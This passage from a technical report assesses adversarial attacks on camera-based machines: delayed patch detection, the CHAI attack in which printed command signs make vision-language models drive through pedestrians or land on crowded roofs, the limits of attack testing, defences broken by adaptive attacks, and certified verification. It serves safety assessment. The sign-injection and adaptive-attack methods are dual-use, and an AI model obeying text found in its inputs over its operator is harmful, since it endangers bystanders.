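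An alarm that takes two seconds to detect a patch would therefore come too late to prevent most of these tasks from failing. It could also come too late to protect a bystander, because an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second covers half a metre in that time. Wu and colleagues found that delay also mattered when they left the patch in place and switched to a network trained to cope with it. On the long tasks, 47.4% of runs succeeded if the switch came after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% if it came after two seconds. A test report should state how long the patch was visible and what the robot did afterwards, including how close it came to people.

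All of this evidence comes from one type of patch, which Wu and colleagues pasted into the images digitally. A printed patch might have a weaker effect as the arm moves and the wrist camera's view of it changes.

### Signs that a model reads as commands

A vision-language model can also go wrong when it reads the scene correctly. In Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues' *CHAI* (2025), the attacker shows the camera a sign with a short written command, and the model obeys the sign instead of its operator. The paper covers three jobs:

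- **Driving:** a car is waiting at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and the sign is meant to make it drive on. The driving program, DriveLM, asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then has it choose an action.
- **Drone landing:** a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and a sign on the crowded one is meant to attract it there.
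- **Tracking:** a drone is searching for a missing police car, and a sign on top of another car is meant to make it follow that car.

The wording alone does not decide whether a sign works. In one example, the car ignored a sign saying "Proceed" in one set of colours and obeyed the same word in another. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for the wording and colours together. If *q* is the text that tells the model its job, *I*<sub>*i*</sub> is one of *n* photographs and *y*\* is the answer the attacker wants, the search looks for the sign *s* that makes this count as large as possible:

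Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**[ *f*(*q*, *I*<sub>*i*</sub> with *s*) = *y*\* ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Using many photographs makes the sign work from more than one view, as in the patch attacks on road signs. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to query the model and know *q*, which a manufacturer might keep secret.

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. On the photographs used in the search, the signs worked on GPT-4o 81.8% of the time for driving, 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 54.7%, 66.4% and 92.5%. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, higher than either model's result in the paper's table. The table below shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on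 new photographs, with and without the sign.

| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

Even without a sign, InternVL2.5 chose the dangerous answer at the crossing a third of the time, which should already rule it out for that job. The sign added 18 percentage points, but each figure has a margin of about 15 points and the ranges overlap, so the true effect could be small. For GPT-4o, the sign clearly caused nearly all of the errors. The paper calls these results "transferability", but only the photographs were new, so the results do not show that a sign designed for one model works on another.

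### From a wrong answer to a collision

The rates above are for individual components, so they are not crash rates. One wrong answer from the model may not cause a crash. Suppose the nearest pedestrian is three metres ahead, the model answers once a second, and the car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². After one wrong answer, the car has moved one metre and is travelling at 2 m/s. If the next answer is correct, the car can brake at 6 m/s² and stop within another 33 centimetres. If the next answer is also wrong, the car reaches the pedestrian 1.7 seconds after setting off.

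If each answer is wrong 82% of the time and the answers are independent, the chance of two wrong answers in a row is 67%. Here it is probably nearer 82%, because the sign stays in view and the scene hardly changes. An emergency brake that does not use the language model could still prevent the collision.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and showed them to a small robot vehicle, whose model gave the answer the attacker wanted at least 87% of the time in the most successful setting. The attack therefore can work with printed signs and a real camera, but a full-size car at speed might react differently because its camera would have less time to capture a legible image of the sign.

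### How written commands differ from pixel patterns

Unlike a computed patch, which depends on how a particular network responds to its pixels, a written command works through its meaning. Passers-by can read it too and might report a sign telling cars to drive through pedestrians, but a single word such as "Proceed" would look less suspicious. The lettering also does not depend on faint details that a printer or camera might lose.

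The two attacks call for different tests. A conventional sign detector recognizes only a fixed list of signs, so a sentence on a poster gives it no new instruction. It can still respond to a listed sign in the wrong place, as Waymo's cars did with the stop sign on a T-shirt. A vision-language model can respond to any sentence it can read, and testing whether it detects every pedestrian would not reveal that weakness. Better reading may worsen the problem. Burbano and colleagues attribute the signs' greater success on new photographs with GPT-4o to that model's superior text recognition.

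A car has to obey signs such as "Road closed", so telling its model to ignore all writing is not a solution. An assessor can begin with cheap trials of plain printed commands in several wordings, colours and languages, since the attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Testing signs of the same size with unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from the command rather than from the presence of a sign.

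Burbano and colleagues got their driving results from a research program and a small robot vehicle, not a production car. Both of the models in the table are now old. Before applying the results to a car on sale, an assessor would have to find out from the manufacturer whether a language model influences the car's movements and which other parts of the software can override it.

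## Why passing attack tests does not bound the risk

If a car, plant or robot comes through a series of attack trials without doing anything unsafe, the number of trials limits what an assessor can conclude. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same unknown chance *p* of an unsafe event. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

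*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A machine that fails more often than this would pass all *n* trials less than one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by *n*. Three runs in which the attack fails, as in the tests of production cars, are compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. A limit of one in a million would require about three million trials, far more than anyone could do with printed signs and full-size cars.

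### An opponent who keeps looking

Even 3,000 trials without a failure give a valid limit on the failure rate only if the machine later meets the same mix of inputs as in the test, and an attacker changes that mix. Suppose a tester runs a search for adversarial patches 300 times, prints the results and finds that none of them works. Up to 1% of the patches the search produces might still work. If 1% do, an attacker who runs the search another 300 times has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The attacker then puts up only that patch, and the failure rate at the junction where it is posted could be close to 100%.

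Some attackers search for much longer. Swearingen's team ran 31.7 million digital tests to find a pattern for the Toyota. If each test had been independent, with a one in ten million chance of success, the chance of finding at least one working pattern would have been 96%.

Random testing can miss errors that a deliberate search finds easily. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The spheres had 500 dimensions, so each point was a list of 500 numbers. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, which means, with 95% confidence, that its error rate on such points was below about one in seven million. A gradient search still found errors on the smaller sphere at an average distance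 of 0.18 from typical points. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Ordinary driving resembles the random test. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without missing a stop sign, while attackers have altered the signs on one mile in a billion. The fleet had only about a 10% chance of passing an altered sign, so its record would probably look the same whether the attack always works or never does. The miles are still good evidence of how the cars handle glare, worn signs and other everyday conditions.

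An attacker without a copy of the car's neural network has to try each pattern on a real car or rely on a pattern made for another network to fool this one, and many patterns that work digitally fail when printed. So if a well-equipped tester finds no attack that works, an amateur is less likely to succeed. But that result doesn't justify putting the attacker's chance of success at a figure such as 1%, because the chance depends on how long and how well the attacker searches.

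### One pattern and a whole fleet

Cars of the same model usually run the same network, so a pattern that fools one may fool them all. Engineers call this correlated failure. Suppose 1,000 such cars drive past a pattern in a day. If the pattern has an independent 1% chance of fooling each car, it will fool about ten, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the pattern works on this version of the software, and that if it does, it fools every car. The average is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Real cases lie in between, since the cars pass in different light and at different speeds.

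Correlation also affects how an assessor should count trials. Driving 300 identical cars past one patch tests 300 approaches, but only one network and one patch. The assessor learns something about the effects of light and speed, but very little about whether another patch would work. In a plant, a second anomaly detector will miss the same readings as the first if both run identical networks on the same data.

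A software update that retrains the network changes its parameters, so trials on the old version no longer count towards *n* for the new one. The update may remove a weakness or add one. If each version has an independent 2% chance of a serious weakness that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of 24 monthly versions has such a weakness is 38%.

### Defences that passed their inventors' tests

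Defences against adversarial attacks have repeatedly done well in tests and later failed against a better attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this pattern as a persistent cycle, starting with early work that evaded all ten detection methods it examined.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradients useless, often unintentionally, so the standard white-box attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. New attacks beat six of those seven completely and the other partly.

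One defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale became six ones and four zeros. The input then changes in jumps, which gradients cannot describe. The inventors combined this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when calculating the gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. The inventors' own results had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure. An attack designed on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full knowledge of the defence should do at least as well as one without it.

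Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, and every one performed substantially worse than claimed. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

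One of the 13 defenses kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which made the output jump after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and showed them how to change the image to fool the network. Another defense flagged images whose scores reacted unusually to added noise. They beat it by searching for altered images with the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detector flagged none of these, though it mistakenly flagged some ordinary images.

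| Defence | Inventors' result under attack | Result under a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness as ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Detecting unusual reactions to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

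The inventors of the resizing defence considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by averaging over its random changes, the same method used to find patterns that work from many viewpoints.

### What evaluation practice became

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of misleading gradients. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing this checklist does not prove that a test was sound, because some defences with misleading gradients don't show the signs.

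Many researchers now also use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, ranks them by their results under AutoAttack. Using the same attacks on every network makes the results comparable, but the attacks are not tailored to any defence. One network on the leaderboard had been built from another network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% after testers added an attack designed on that other network.

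It now seems possible to automate adaptive attacks at least partly, although Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded that nobody could, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from known parts to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language models do the whole job. One agent broke 13% of real published defences without help, and one with a stronger model broke 21%. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the share is probably higher now, and an attacker may need less expertise than the 2020 results suggest.

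A manufacturer that fixes a weakness has to start testing again, because an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to use knowledge of the modification, according to Athalye and colleagues. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

### How far robust accuracy has come

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attacker may alter the images within a stated limit. The most common benchmark is CIFAR-10, which has photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the results for the 30 defended ImageNet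 networks on RobustBench, which were tested with a limit of 4 steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 defended networks | 73.12% | 46.69% |

An attacker can therefore still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about a quarter of the images, and classifying those images is far simpler than interpreting a street scene. That network set the record in 2024, and Bunzel found no newer CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard. Bunzel names a different network as the most robust, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but RobustBench also lists a tailored attack that cut that network's score to 73.10%. All these scores are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack can only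 lower them.

Defended networks also make more ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, their clean accuracy averaged 8.5 percentage points below that of undefended networks of the same design. In the earlier break-even calculation, a one-point loss broke even if an error caused by an attacker did about 10,600 times as much harm as an ordinary one. An 8.5-point loss would raise that ratio to more than 90,000. The best defended networks lose less than the average, so an assessor should ask for the clean accuracy of the same design without the defence.

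More data and computing have steadily improved robustness, but the gains require a great deal of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to plan the record network, which raised the record by about three points. Training it took 300 million computer-generated images and more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. The curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Reaching that level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

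In a small trial in the same paper, human accuracy also leveled off near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. The remaining gap is therefore smaller than the 26.29 points between 73.71% and 100%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* also found diminishing returns from adding computing power. The curve describes the training methods of 2024, and better methods could change it.

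### Competing explanations of the fragility

If researchers knew why small changes fool neural networks, they could predict which untested changes would do so. Goodfellow and colleagues described one explanation, which is that many small effects add up. Several other explanations also have some evidence.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on patterns that help to classify images but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they gave each CIFAR-10 training photograph a new label and altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A person would see mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

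The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real photographs.

If this explanation is right, a new system trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same patterns and share the old system's weaknesses, even if its design is different. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network worked most often against the designs that had learned most from those pictures. A plant that buys a second detector from another supplier may therefore gain less protection than it expects if both suppliers trained on the same recordings.

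The explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that another researcher designed not to transfer, and networks could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of parameters, so a new network would have different ones.

A geometric explanation starts from the number of values in an input. For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

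*d* = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ) / √*n*,

where μ is the share of points that the network gets wrong, *n* is now the number of dimensions, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, *d* is 2.33 divided by 22.4, or 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it is 0.21. Making the network 10,000 times as accurate only doubles the distance, whatever the network's design. A new system that reads more pixels would, on this account, be no safer unless its ordinary error rate fell dramatically.

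*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for other kinds of data, but real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the theorems as a warning and argues that they are unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. Even on the spheres, the errors were avoidable, because a simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary when Gilmer and colleagues gave it unlimited data. With only a million training points, that network made no mistakes in 20 million random tests, but 325 of the 500 numbers that defined its boundary were wrong.

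Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. After repeating this many times with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If a small change can make a network classify almost any image as a cat, adversarial examples are easy to find.

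Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, though even the most robust had about 250. If this relationship holds for driving networks, engineers could estimate how fragile a new network is before anyone has designed an attack on it. So far the evidence from real networks is a correlation, and adversarial training might change both robust accuracy and the number of directions without one causing the other.

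Too little training data is a third possible explanation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping clouds of points in *d* dimensions. One example can be enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy, but withstanding attacks of a fixed size takes roughly √*d* times as many examples, whatever the training method. √*d* is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 1,700 for an image from a one-megapixel colour camera. These figures ignore constants in the proof, and a manufacturer cannot use them to decide how much footage to collect, but they show how the amount of data needed grows with resolution.

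Schmidt and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood nearly all attacks on its training images but only 47% of those on new images, as would happen if it had too little training data. If that is the cause, more data should make a new system more robust, and the later gains from computer-generated images are consistent with this. Bartoldson and colleagues' curve suggests that data alone won't close the gap. The need for extra data also depends on the task. In a second model, whose inputs were only black or white, a simple rounding step removed that need.

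Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are fragile because they store more concepts than they have separate units for, so the concepts overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy networks, changing the overlap changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In a full-size image network, they tested only whether adversarial training changed the overlap. If they are right, a new system's fragility depends on how much its concepts overlap, which attack tests don't measure. They say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

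### From tested attacks to untested ones

Engineers can infer that a steel beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, because a well-tested theory connects the two loads. No comparable theory connects one adversarial attack to another, so what a passed test shows depends on why the system is fragile. Suppose a manufacturer replaces its sign detector with a new design trained on the same footage, and 20 patches that fooled the old detector no longer work. If shared brittle patterns cause most of the fragility, the result is encouraging, because the new network should have had the same weakness and apparently does not. If most adversarial examples are blind spots of particular parameters, the old patches were likely to fail anyway, and the new network has blind spots that nobody has looked for. If the cause is too little data, training on the same footage has not fixed it.

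In experiments, robustness to one kind of change often fails to carry over to another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting an image's colours without changing its brightness cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, no better than guessing. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these attacks, robust accuracy was below random guessing.

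Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved for a geometric model that robustness to changes measured in one way can come at the expense of robustness to changes measured in another. One measure might be the largest change to any pixel, and the other the combined size of all the changes. Training a network against the attacks in a test plan could therefore improve its test results while making it more vulnerable to an attack outside the plan.

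Extrapolating from a short search to a longer one of the same kind is more promising. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attacks on language models succeeded steadily more often as the attacker used more computing. Attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did from adversarial training, though larger models might favour the defender in the long run. A tester of a robot or car could run the same search with 1, 10 and 100 hours of computing and plot the success rate. If the rate is still rising at 100 hours, the low rate at one hour mostly reflects how briefly the tester searched. If it has levelled off, the tester has some evidence about that kind of search, but only a mathematical proof can show that no change within a stated limit would succeed.

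## What can be proved about a network under attack

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a network's output cannot change under a stated set of input changes. In the notation used earlier for adversarial examples, it is a proof that

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) for every *d* in *D*.

The proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so a cleverer search for attacks cannot overturn it, as it has overturned many defences that were only tested. But the proof holds only for changes inside *D* and only for one set of parameters, so a retrained network needs a new proof. It also doesn't show that the output is right. A network that misses a pedestrian in the original image could be certified to miss her in every altered version in *D*.

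### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest certificates come from interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take. Suppose a network reports an obstacle when its output *y* is above zero, and calculates *y* from two sensor readings:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)
*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)
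*y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.45

With *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.4, *y* is 0.35 and the network reports an obstacle. The table gives the bounds when an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.05 or up to 0.1.

| Largest change | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
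| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.05 to 0.75 |

For changes of up to 0.05, *y* stays above zero, which proves that no such attack can hide the obstacle. For changes of up to 0.1, the lower bound is negative, so the method proves nothing, even though no attack of that size can hide the obstacle either. The bound is too low because interval bounds combine the lowest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which requires *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.5, with the highest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which requires *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.7. In a deep network, this kind of error grows from layer to layer, until the bounds are often too wide to prove anything.

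Better methods bound each unit with a formula that depends on the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. Here *x*<sub>1</sub> never falls below *x*<sub>2</sub>, so *y* is 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.45, which is at least 0.15.

### Splitting the problem until every part has an answer

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. When its bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem. In the example, it could consider *x*<sub>1</sub> from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 separately. Interval bounds then give a lowest *y* of 0.05 in each half, which proves the property for the whole range.

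The verifier can also split the problem into cases by what a unit does. A unit that computes max(0, *z*) either passes *z* on or outputs zero, and the network is easier to bound when the verifier treats these cases separately. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 could produce about a billion. In practice, good bounds settle most cases early.

The classic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers wrote ten properties for them, one of which is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking each property on the relevant networks gives 186 questions. The first attempts to answer them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International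 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now answered all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question. For 47 of the questions, the programs found an input that breaks the property.

The table gives results for the winning program, α,β-CROWN, on five of the competition's sets of questions.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
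|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A large network can be easy to verify if the permitted change leaves few units undecided, and some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign questions allow every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps, with nine questions at each level. Of these 45 questions, 36 had counterexamples, so at least nine counterexamples changed no pixel by more than three steps.

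α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 properties of a YOLO detector, but it was a cut-down version that takes images 52 pixels square. The property was that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A car's planner also needs the box to be in the right place.

Networks trained to be easy to certify are less accurate. The competition included CIFAR-10 networks trained this way for changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The one with higher provable robustness classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly and had certificates for 35.49%. Both figures are far below those of the best adversarially trained network, although that network's robust accuracy is only an upper limit.

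Verifiers also have bugs. One program in the competition gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and another gave 58. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. On a set of image networks that use attention, a program called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the set contained too few known counterexamples to expose a false proof. An assessor should therefore want a second verifier's result, or a proof that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

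Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while a car's computer rounds numbers. Among 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other programs refuted 17. These total 51, so at least one question received opposite answers, and the judges penalised neither answer. The rules allow a counterexample whose output falls short of breaking the limit by up to 0.0001, which probably explains how both answers were accepted.

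### Randomized smoothing and the size of a sticker

Randomized smoothing works on a network of any size because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to every value in the image, repeats this for many copies and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability of the commonest class and *p*<sub>B</sub> that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the output cannot change while the attacker's change is smaller than

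*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)).

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. As before, Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius *R* is 0.32.

An attacker who changes the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The share of copies in the correct class then falls to Φ(1.28 − size / 0.25). When the size of the change reaches 0.32, that share is Φ(0), or 50%, and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

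Now suppose that somebody puts a sticker in the scene. A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If the sticker changes 1% of them by 0.5 each, its size is

√(1,505 × 0.5²) = 19.4,

which is about 60 times the certified radius. Changing just one value by 0.5 would already exceed the radius. If the attacker instead spread a change of 0.32 evenly over the whole image, each value would move by about a fifth of one brightness step.

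More computing would not close this gap. Nobody can calculate *p*<sub>A</sub> exactly, so the tester estimates it by running the network many times, and the certificate holds only at a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be 0.95, a twentieth of the sticker's size. A radius of 19.4 with that many copies would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5, five times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in such an image. Sharper cameras would not help much. Their images tolerate more noise, but the size of a sticker covering the same share of the picture grows about as fast.

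The certificate doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, so a sticker that makes a larger change may or may not fool the network. Even at modest radii, many images can't be certified and ordinary accuracy suffers. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs for a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

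### Certificates made for patches

A certificate can cover a sticker if its *D* describes one. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) allows the attacker to put anything inside one square, anywhere in the image. The defender has to assume a maximum size for the square in advance.

PatchCleanser covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs an ordinary classifier, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one mask completely hides the attacker's patch, wherever it is. If all the masked images get the same label, PatchCleanser outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask in each position in turn. If one of these images keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If none does, it outputs the majority label.

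This works for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that hides the patch removes its effect, and the classifier gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. A wrong minority label will not hold under every second mask, because one of them will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The proof does not depend on what is printed on the patch, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

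On ImageNet, with masks sized for a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that satisfied the condition, was 62.1%. PatchCleanser's certificate would cover the 1% sticker that was 60 times too large for the smoothing certificate, if the sticker fitted inside the square. But checking the condition requires the correct label, which a car on the road does not have. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the defence would hold, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for any individual image outside the test set.

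The cost depends on the number of masks. *PatchCURE* (2023), which tries to make such defences cheaper, gives the rule that for a patch *p* pixels wide and masks placed *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

pixels wide. A 2% patch in a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. If the masks are 33 pixels apart, they have to be 64 pixels wide, and 36 of them cover the image. The classifier then runs 36 times even when nobody is attacking, or 1,080 times a second for a camera that takes 30 images a second. Using fewer masks saves time but makes each one larger, so it hides more of the scene. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for images with a single label, and extends the method to images with several.

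A street scene is a harder case than a photograph of one object. Suppose a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and takes images 1,000 pixels square. A patch 30 centimetres wide then appears 30 pixels wide at a distance of 10 metres, so the defender would again need masks about 64 pixels wide, but would need 900 of them. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears only 57 pixels tall at 30 metres, so one mask could cover her completely and prevent the classifier from recognising her. The certificate also fails if the attack covers more of the image than assumed, as a poster over a whole stop sign or an infrared projection might when the car is close.

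### Proofs about a machine that steers by camera

Each of these certificates covers one image. To prove that a machine stays safe in a closed loop, an engineer has to account for every position it might reach and every image its camera might take there.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies verification to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. To avoid defining every image that looks like a runway, the researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to draw the camera's view. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene, for example by moving the dashes of the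 centre line. Together, the two networks turn these four numbers into a steering command whose range a verifier can bound.

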